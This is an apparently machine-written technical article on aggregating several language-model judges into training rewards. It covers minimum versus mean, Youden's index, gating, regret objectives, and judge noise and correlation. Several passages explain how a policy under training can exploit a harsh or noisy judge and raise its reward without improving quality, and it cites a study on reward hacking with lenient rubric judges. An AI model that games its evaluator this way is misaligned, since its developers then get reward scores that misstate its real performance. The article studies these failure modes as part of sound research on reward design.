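For pass/fail judges, the minimum passes a response only if every judge accepts it. Let α be the probability that a judge accepts a bad response, and β the probability that it rejects a good one. If N judges err independently, they all accept a bad response with probability α^N and a good one with probability (1 − β)^N. Both probabilities fall as judges are added. The difference between them, *Youden's index* Y = (1 − β)^N − α^N, measures how well the judges together tell good responses from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often.

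With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the panel performs as follows.

| Judges | Accepts a bad response | Accepts a good response | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 59% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 35% | 0.35 |

The second judge removes 21 percentage points of false acceptances and adds 9 points of false rejections. By the fifth judge, few false acceptances are left to remove, but each new judge still rejects a tenth of the remaining good responses. Five judges are therefore slightly worse than one by this measure, and ten are much worse.

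Adding a judge to a panel of N raises Y only if the false acceptances it removes outnumber the false rejections it adds, which means

(1 − α)α^N > β(1 − β)^N

For α = 0.3, the best number of judges is two if β is 0.1 and four if β is 0.01. If β is also 0.3, adding a second judge doesn't help. Requiring unanimity therefore works better when judges rarely reject good responses. Requiring only four approvals from the original five judges would accept 92% of good responses and 3% of bad ones, for a Y of 0.89.

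The error rates in the table are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a mathematics benchmark. At those rates, two judges would again be best. The assumption that judges err independently is less realistic. If all the judges accept the same 5% of bad responses, adding more judges cannot bring the false acceptance rate below 5%.

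### Why Youden's index governs learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of Y determines whether GRPO improves or worsens a policy.

1. The reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the average reward of a good response is the probability that the panel accepts it. The same holds for a bad response. The gap between the two averages is Y.
2. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from every reward, which leaves the gap unchanged.
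3. It then divides by the standard deviation s of the rewards, so the gap in average advantage is Y/s.
4. Each update moves probability from bad responses to good ones in proportion to this gap.

For small updates and very large groups, the share p of bad responses changes at the rate

−η (Y/s) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If Y is positive, the share of bad responses falls. If Y is zero, it drifts without direction, and if Y is negative, training makes the policy worse. The factor p²(1 − p)² slows progress when nearly all the responses are bad or nearly all are good. If p is exactly 1, the policy never improves, because training has no good response to reinforce.

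The speed depends on both Youden's index Y and s, which also varies with the panel. A strict panel accepts few responses, which makes s small and the advantages large. If half of the responses are good, going from one judge to ten in the earlier example lowers Y by 42% but Y/s by only 25%, from 1.22 to 0.92. If only a tenth are good, the same change raises Y/s from 1.25 to 1.90, because false acceptances do more damage when most responses are bad.

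Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with groups of 8 responses. They ran the model's programs against tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Youden's index | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
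| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow Y closely, including the collapse when Y turns negative. At Y = 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues regard this as support for their theory, but the late-training rates they derive suggest that false rejections do more harm. In their model, the share of bad responses eventually shrinks as 1/t² over training time t if there are no false rejections, but only as 1/t if there are any.

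The factor 1/s is a better explanation. When a model solves 13% of its attempts, Y/s is 1.55 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.68 if they are all false acceptances. The theory therefore predicts that, early in training, the model learns faster from the stricter judge.

The theory also implies that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as Y is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that at Y = 0.5 a model needs roughly twice as many steps. Their runs were too short to test whether the endpoint stays the same, and it does not if training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a lower Y leaves it with more bad responses.

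### Where the theory falls short

Models differ more in their tolerance of noise than Y would suggest. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted (Y = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% inverted, although Y was higher, at 0.4.

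The pattern of the errors matters as well as their rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and compared several kinds of noise at the same 10% rate. The best validation score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they inverted the rewards of whole groups, and 0.864 when they inverted the rewards of single responses. They did only two training runs with single-response noise, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

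The random errors in this section affect single responses. In these runs, such errors did more harm than inverting all the rewards in a group, and part of the reason is algebraic. Inverting a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantages are 1 − 2e times the correct ones, so they keep the correct sign as long as e is below one half. Inverting single rewards instead changes the ranking within the group.

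The theory also assumes errors are random each time, but real errors often repeat. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that a weak set of software tests accepts the same wrong program whenever the policy writes it. Such errors do not average out over training. But when Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with either the original tests or a much larger set, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems, even though the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. The runs lasted 400 steps, so they do not rule out greater harm from longer training.

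### Groups in which every response fails

If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. This happens often with pass/fail rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that a whole group fails as (1 − a)^G, where a is the chance that one response passes and G is the group size. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends tracking the share of these groups from the first training step, because the other measurements can look normal after learning has stopped.

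Requiring unanimity makes all-fail groups more common because it makes every response less likely to pass. Suppose a tenth of the responses to a hard prompt are good. Even a perfect judge fails all eight responses in a group 43% of the time, because that is how often none of them is good. With the earlier error rates, a single judge fails all eight only 3% of the time, mostly because it accepts many bad responses. Five judges fail all eight 60% of the time, and ten judges 75% of the time.

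The average update toward good responses accounts for both effects. It is proportional to the average of √(k(G − k)), where k is the number of the G responses that pass, multiplied by how much more likely a passed response is to be good than a failed one. The values below are for groups of eight, relative to a single judge.

| Judges | All eight fail (10% good) | Average update (10% good) | All eight fail (50% good) | Average update (50% good) |
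|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.37 | 0.8% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.43 | 2% | 1.18 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.25 | 6% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.77 | 22% | 0.67 |
| One perfect judge | 43% | 2.03 | 0.4% | 1.64 |

At these error rates, requiring two or three approvals speeds up learning. Requiring five still helps on hard prompts but is hardly better than using one judge on easier ones, and requiring ten slows learning on both. Larger groups of responses reduce the problem. With groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, all the responses to the hard prompt fail the five-judge panel only 2% of the time.

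*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that performance was lower when a larger share of groups were all-fail, meaning that the model failed every attempt at the problem. This is only a correlation, and a weaker model would fail whole groups more often anyway.

Under the minimum, a single judge can also remove all differences between the rewards in a group. If one of five judges misunderstands a prompt and rejects all eight responses, every reward is zero, even if the other four judges rank the responses perfectly. Under the mean, that judge's rejections affect all eight rewards equally, so the other judges' ranking is preserved.

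## Which judge ends up setting the reward?

If the reward is the lowest of five judges' scores and the judges have the same error distribution, each judge sets the reward for a fifth of responses. Judges on a real panel differ, so some set the reward more often than others. A judge can give the lowest score more often because its scores are noisier than the others' or because they are lower on average.

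### Noise and harshness

Suppose four judges have no offset and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how the minimum depends on the fifth judge. The last column is the variance of the reward among equally good responses.

| Fifth judge | How often it sets the reward | Average shortfall of the reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
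| Same as the others | 20% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Error SD of 2 | 31% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Error SD of 3 | 37% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Error SD of 10 | 46% | 4.5 | 30 |
| Scores 1 point low | 49% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores 2 points low | 79% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Scores 3 points low | 95% | 3.0 | 0.9 |

If the judges' errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a noisy judge sets the reward less than half the time, however noisy it is. To set the reward, it must give the lowest of the five scores. It scores below any one other judge exactly half the time, and having to score below the other three as well can only reduce that share.

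There is no such limit on how often a harsh judge can set the reward. A judge that scores 1 point low sets it about half the time, because the lowest of the other four is typically about 1 point low too. Adding noise to a very harsh judge makes it set the reward less often. If the judge that scores 2 points low also has an error SD of 3, its share falls from 79% to 62%. A lenient judge that scores 2 points high sets the reward less than 1% of the time, so it rarely catches a fault that the others missed.

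A noisy judge sets the reward less often than a harsh one, but it can do more damage. A judge with an error SD of 3 is on average 3 points too low when it sets the reward, compared with 1.1 points for the other judges. It also accounts for about 97% of the rewards that are more than 3 points too low. Adding this judge to the four good ones raises the variance of the minimum from 0.5 to 2.2, which makes the panel noisier than any one of its good members. The variance of the mean rises only from 0.25 to 0.52. A judge that is harsh but otherwise accurate pushes the variance of the minimum toward 1, the variance of a single judge, so a developer paying for five judges gets roughly the information of one.

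These shares apply when each response gets its own minimum. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper on users with conflicting preferences, instead learns a reward model for each group of users and maximizes the lowest group average. Averaging over many responses removes random error, so noise doesn't make a judge more likely to set the reward. But if the judges differ only in their offsets, the harshest one now always sets it.

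*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) describes the solution to that problem as putting all the weight on a single, least favorable reward model. This is correct if that model still gives the lowest average after the policy has trained on it alone. But if two reward models give high scores to opposite behaviors, training on either one makes the other's average the lowest, so the solution gives weight to both.

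### What the policy learns from the binding judge

Selection favors responses that the noisy judge happened to overrate. When all five judges overrate a response, so that even the minimum score is too high, the noisy judge, with an error SD of 3, overrates it by 2.4 points on average, and each of the others by 0.8. A best-of-100 search over equally good responses usually finds at least one such response, and most of that response's advantage would disappear if the judges scored it again with fresh errors.

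Training also steers the policy toward whatever the binding judge scores highly. If a change in style slightly raises only one judge's scores, the average reward rises by that increase times the judge's share of control. The reward rises at a rate of 0.79 points per point of increase for the judge that scores 2 points low, compared with 0.05 for each of the other judges. If the reward were the mean of the judges' scores, the rate would be 0.2 for every judge.

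The harsh judge's influence shrinks as the policy caters to it, because its scores catch up with the others'. Once its scores have risen by 2 points, its share is back to 20%, but the average reward has risen by about 1 point with no change in quality. Taking the minimum does limit how much the policy can gain by fooling a single judge. On a panel of five equal judges, raising one judge's scores without limit adds only 0.13 points to the average reward. For the harsh judge, the limit is 1.1 points.

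A small improvement that raises only the other judges' scores adds nothing to the reward. Weighted sums of criteria can cause a milder version of this problem. *CriPO* (2026) describes "suppressed criteria", which some responses in a GRPO group satisfy without getting a positive advantage, because their total reward is no higher than the group's average. Training then fails to reinforce the good behavior or even discourages it.

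### Following the weakest criterion on purpose

When judges score different criteria, designers may want the lowest score to decide the result. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the lower of two scores to choose training examples for conversational models, applying their method to each turn of a conversation.

1. The policy writes eight candidate replies. Different prompts push some toward the task and others toward rapport.
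2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for practical achievement and, separately, for emotional quality.
3. The reply with the highest minimum becomes the preferred example, and the one with the lowest minimum becomes the rejected example. The sum of the two scores breaks ties. The method drops the pair if the two minimums differ by less than 0.25.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

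Compared with the fine-tuned model that the method started from, the average achievement score on 406 held-out turns of emotional-support conversations rose from 0.53 to 0.72, the average emotional score from 0.47 to 0.71, and the average minimum from 0.37 to 0.64. In price negotiations, with a different, larger model, the average minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

The gains were smaller where the starting model was already balanced. In negotiations against a simulated buyer, the advantage in the minimum was 0.077 on the first turn but 0.001 over eight turns. In simulated support conversations, the trained model still had an advantage of 0.145 over its fine-tuned starting point after ten turns, but it averaged 0.292, compared with 0.315 for the original model before fine-tuning.

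These results do not establish that the minimum is better than the sum. Tu and colleagues do not report training a policy on pairs chosen by the sum of the two scores, and learning from the best of eight replies could raise both scores under either rule. The same judge chose the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from the policy adapting to that judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares alternatives for its medical rubrics. Asking the judge to score the whole list of criteria at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost quality, compared with a third when criteria were grouped and every criterion in a group had to pass.

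### Score ranges decide which criterion matters

A criterion can have the lowest score because the response is weak on it or because the judge uses a lower part of the scale for it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, model the score on criterion k as

Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

where Yₖ is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if not, aₖ is the average score of responses that do not satisfy it, and εₖ is the remaining error. The *reward gain* Δₖ is how much higher the judge scores responses that satisfy the criterion, on average. In an equal-weight mean of K criteria, satisfying criterion k adds Δₖ/K to the expected reward, so equal weights do not give equal influence. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gains averaged 22 on a log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of about 9.

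Under the minimum, the level of the scores matters as well as the gain. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for clarity if a response is clear and 0.2 if it is not, but only 0.15 for originality if it is original and 0.05 if it is not. Under the mean, clarity has seven times as much influence on the reward as originality. Under the minimum, clarity has no influence, because the lowest clarity score is higher than the highest originality score.

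Equalizing the gains seems an obvious repair for the mean, but it made rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that unsatisfied responses averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1. The share of response groups that the judge's scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. To explain this, they split the reward difference between a better and a worse response into three parts:

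- The base signal is the number of extra criteria that the better response satisfies, multiplied by the average gain and divided by K.
- The imbalance term is positive if the criteria that favor the better response have larger gains than those that favor the worse one.
- The residual term contains the judge's remaining errors.

The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance term was positive, but 86.4% when it was negative. Rescaling removes this term but divides each criterion's errors by that criterion's gain, so errors on low-gain criteria grow relative to the rest.

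Their alternative limits the influence of extreme scores, rather than letting the lowest score alone set the reward, as the minimum does. It divides all the scores for a group of responses into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored from 10 to 100. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the mean of the raw scores, and 52.2 after training on the mean of the clipped scores, averaged over three runs.

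GRPO divides the combined reward by a single standard deviation, so differences in scale between the individual rewards remain. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounts for 91% of the combined reward's variance. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes the rewards separately before adding them.

### Letting one criterion gate another

A gate gives one criterion control over the credit for another, without letting it set the whole reward. For example, a response should earn little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric and use it to discount the scores. If a criterion has score p and its prerequisite has adjusted score q, the criterion's adjusted score is

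p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

λ is the fraction of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion is relevant only when the prerequisite holds. With p = 0.9, q = 0.4 and a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score is 0.47. A hard gate with a cutoff of 0.5 would reduce it to zero.

Their method, GEAR, did better than both a plain weighted sum and hard gating in GRPO training. Averaged over three benchmarks of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates did worse than the sum because they discard valid credit when the judge is noisy. In 300 human-labeled cases, GEAR preserved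 65% of the credit that responses had earned, compared with 23% for hard gates. It also cut unearned credit from 0.082 to 0.010.

The choice of gates also affects the score. When Lv and colleagues rewired the graph at random, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 from a plain sum. A developer therefore needs to know something about which criteria depend on which.

Yu and colleagues give this kind of control only to essential criteria. Their rule tolerates one essential criterion being only partly met, but two reduce the reward to zero. With one set of training data, their system averaged 78.1 across 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4 when the reward checked only final answers. They changed the grading as well as the aggregation, so gating may explain only part of that gain.

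### Penalizing regret instead of value

Worst-case training has a similar problem in supervised learning. A common method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss. In an experiment in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), one of three groups had 20% of its labels flipped at random, and the method then trained only on that group. Training could not reduce the group's average loss below a certain level because of the flipped labels, so the noise had the same effect as a harsh judge.

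Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimizing the worst regret instead of the worst loss. A model's regret on a data source is its loss there minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on the same source:

minimize over models f: maximum over sources P of [loss of f on P − lowest achievable loss on P]

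In their example, source 1 always produces 0.1, while source 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate for the mean of both sources can be either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

| Estimate | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. But the worst-loss rule gives 0.6, because source 2 has an unavoidable loss of 0.25 from its own randomness and so dominates the comparison. Subtracting each source's lowest achievable loss removes this unavoidable part.

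Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain why this works for squared error. The expected loss is the squared distance from the correct prediction plus the variance of the labels, which does not depend on the model. Worst-case regret therefore measures distance from the correct prediction, provided the available models can come close to it on each source. The drawback is that the original method must first find the best model for every source. Hastings and colleagues developed an alternative that avoids this step.

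The same correction helps when groups differ in difficulty for other reasons. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for groups with different sets of recorded tests, because a group with fewer tests may have a higher loss even under the best possible model.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three options and two sources. With slightly simplified numbers, option X has losses of 0 and 1, option Y has 0.5 and 0.9, and option Z has 0.51 and 0.4. Minimizing worst-case loss selects Z, which is arguably the right choice. Minimizing worst-case regret selects Y, because neither Y nor Z comes close to X's loss of 0 on the first source, and Y is slightly closer.

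### Regret in reward-model training

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to a language model trained on one uncertain reward model. Their objective is

minimize over π: maximum over P in U of [maximum over β of J(β, P) − J(π, P)]

π is the policy, P is a possible distribution of the true reward, and J is the average reward a policy earns under P. U is the set of distributions close enough to the learned reward model, and β is the policy that would be best if P were known. The ordinary worst-case approach instead maximizes the lowest value of J(π, P).

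Suppose that, for a single prompt, response i has learned reward rᵢ and the policy gives it probability πᵢ. An adversary can change the rewards by a total of at most δ.

1. To reduce the policy's value, the adversary lowers the reward of its most probable response. The policy's worst-case value is Σπᵢrᵢ − δ max πᵢ.
2. To increase regret, the adversary raises the reward of some response k by δ. A policy that always gave response k would then earn rₖ + δ.
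3. The actual policy gains only δπₖ from the change, so its regret is rₖ + δ(1 − πₖ) − Σπᵢrᵢ.
4. The adversary chooses the k that makes this largest, which is a response with a high learned reward and a low probability.

With learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and δ = 2, the two approaches lead to different policies.

| Objective | Probability of the response with reward 3 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average learned reward |
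|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Worst-case value | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.50 |
| Worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.75 |

The value penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favors. The regret objective hedges toward strong alternatives while still favoring the top response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy, even if the sizes of the learned rewards are wrong.

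During training, the regret method adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards, mainly for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes. Wang and colleagues tested it on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. Averaged over five runs, the largest gain in gold score was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with plain GRPO and 0.79 with the worst-case value method. A simpler version of the regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one response in each group, gained at most 1.17. Wang and colleagues also used a gold reward model to help choose δ and other settings, so a developer without a trusted evaluator might not get the same benefit.

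Their experiment has one uncertain reward model, not a panel, but the regret idea extends to several judges. For each judge, a response's shortfall is the highest score that judge gives any candidate minus the score it gives that response. The regret rule selects the response whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose four judges give response A an 8 and response B a 6, while a harsh fifth judge gives them 4 and 4.5. The minimum selects B because the fifth judge prefers it by half a point. The largest shortfall is 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so the regret rule selects A. A constant offset in a judge's scores no longer matters, because the subtraction cancels it.

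With two candidates, the judge with the largest gap between its two scores decides under the regret rule, so a judge with more random error tends to decide more often. If four judges have an error SD of 1 and the fifth has an error SD of 3, the noisy judge decides 63% of comparisons between equally good responses. Its share approaches 100% as its noise grows, so the ceiling of one half no longer applies. Averaging each judge's scores over many responses before computing regret would reduce this problem, but best-of-n has to choose between individual responses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines its worst-case objective with statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers, because outliers tend to dominate such objectives.

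## How noisy and how independent are automated judges?

The examples so far assumed that a judge's random error has a standard deviation (SD) of about 1 point and that judges err independently. In measurements, random error is about that large, but judges' errors are far from independent.

### Repeating the same request

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same 58 responses 50 times each, from 1 to 10. A judge's scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. When the judges chose the better of two responses, an average of 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their most common verdict on each question. This rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

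Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores. This share is high partly because Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, which left little real variation. The SD of the noise is a better guide to other tasks. The minimum of five judges' scores, with independent errors of that size, would have an SD of 0.4 points, which is larger than the average gap between the paired responses (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other).

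Larger and newer judges are noisy too. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. With one call per response, the judge gave the best response the highest score 71.7% of the time. Averaging eight calls raised this to 81.5%. Part of the gain came from fewer ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. Averaging helped smaller models more, adding 14.4 points for the mini version and 19.1 for the nano version.

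Some tasks produce much more noise than others. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Averaging scores across a benchmark hides much of this noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, graded 200 examples per task ten times and found 95% confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide for the average scores. A policy in training is exposed to the noise in individual scores because it gets a reward for each response.

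### Errors that repeat

A judge that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges changed their verdicts when only the wording of the instructions changed. Each judge graded each item four times, twice with each of two wordings. Comparing how often verdicts differed between wordings with how often they differed between exact repeats separates the effect of wording from random variation between calls.

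When judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, agreement was 18 percentage points lower across reworded instructions than across repeats of the same instructions. The drop was 6 points for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. After accounting for similarities among models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the drops for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set. One Claude Haiku model gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions were identical, but only 79.2% when they were reworded.

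A training run normally uses one prompt wording throughout, so an error caused by the wording recurs whenever the judge scores the same response, and averaging repeated calls does not remove it. If these errors differ from judge to judge, they affect the minimum score in the same way as random error, because each judge can score different responses too low.

Offsets between judges also repeat, and they can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, or about 2.2 points on a 10-point scale. In the earlier example, a judge that scored 2 points low set the reward 79% of the time. Upgrading a judge to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a provider's update could change which judge sets the reward.

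*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that offsets between judges caused over 94% of the variance in benchmark results at its default settings. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but leaves the offsets in place. Constant offsets cancel when best-of-n ranks responses by their mean score across judges, so most of that variance would not affect the choice. Offsets still matter when it ranks by the minimum.

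A judge's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, and the judge could track that without identifying the best response to each one. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

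Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave tied scores to 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Best-of-n and GRPO both depend on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a developer should measure a judge's accuracy on those differences.

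### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 citations from a long report after inserting errors into it. The judges decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for 1,248 decisions in total. Human reviewers checked all the reference labels.

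GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65, when judging whether a source supported the claim. (F1 is a common measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and false positives.) But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. Youden's index, which governs learning speed in the earlier theory, is therefore 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B.

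All eight judges were too strict about relevance. The correct pass rate was 79.3%, but the judges passed between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources. A panel that requires unanimity can't pass more sources than its strictest member does, so a panel that includes the strictest of these judges must reject at least 46% of the relevant sources. The loss could be greater, because other members may reject sources that the strictest judge accepts. These results come from one report with deliberately planted errors, and pass rates on ordinary text could differ.

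Other judges are too lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical rubrics. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited a criterion in 37.1% of its verdicts and wrongly denied one in 1.0%. Like the lenient judge in the earlier example, it would add little to a panel that requires unanimity.

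### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Judges often make the same mistakes, so a panel of n judges carries less information than n independent ones. The *effective number of judges* measures how much less. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ.

1. The variance of the average error is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.
2. If k judges were independent, the variance of their average error would be σ²/k.
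3. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

k equals n when the judges are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.2, even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than five independent judges.

Three studies applied this formula to panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answers were the majority votes of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used five open models with two prompts each to choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether a product description supports a claim such as "color: silver".

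| Study | Judges | Items | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 1,133 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 12,726 | 0.36 | about 2.6 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effective number of independent judges in Kohli's nine-judge panel is 2.07 to 2.31. On two other datasets, the same panel had effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. For the ten judges of Hossain and colleagues, an interval is available for a subset of 400 pairs, where the correlation was 0.18 (0.15 to 0.22). That interval corresponds to an effective number between about 3.4 and 4.3.

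Difficult items explain only part of the correlation. Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real judges at each level of difficulty but otherwise erred independently. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel.

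Using models from different companies does not necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the 400 pairs. These judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (0.42 to 0.68), making them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Changing the prompt did not reliably help either. On the main dataset, errors were as strongly correlated between prompt styles as within them. In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

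A panel with a higher effective number is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open ones and got an effective number of 3.83 and a majority-vote accuracy of 91.5%. A panel of three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.41 but reached 93.3%. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, and judges that make few errors individually need less averaging.

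### What correlation does to the minimum

A standard model of correlated scores, which Afrin and Shihab use in their simulations, gives judge j the error

eⱼ = σ(√ρ c + √(1 − ρ) uⱼ)

Here c is the shared error and uⱼ is the judge's own error. They are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 1. Every judge has the same c, so it doesn't affect which score is lowest. For a response of true quality q, the minimum is

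q + σ√ρ c + σ√(1 − ρ) × (lowest uⱼ)

Taking the lowest score leaves the shared error c unchanged. Because c averages zero, the average shortfall is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent judges. The protection shrinks by the same factor because it comes from the gap between the lowest and average scores. The table shows the results for five judges, with variances as multiples of σ². The last two columns give the chance that the reward exceeds the true quality by more than σ.

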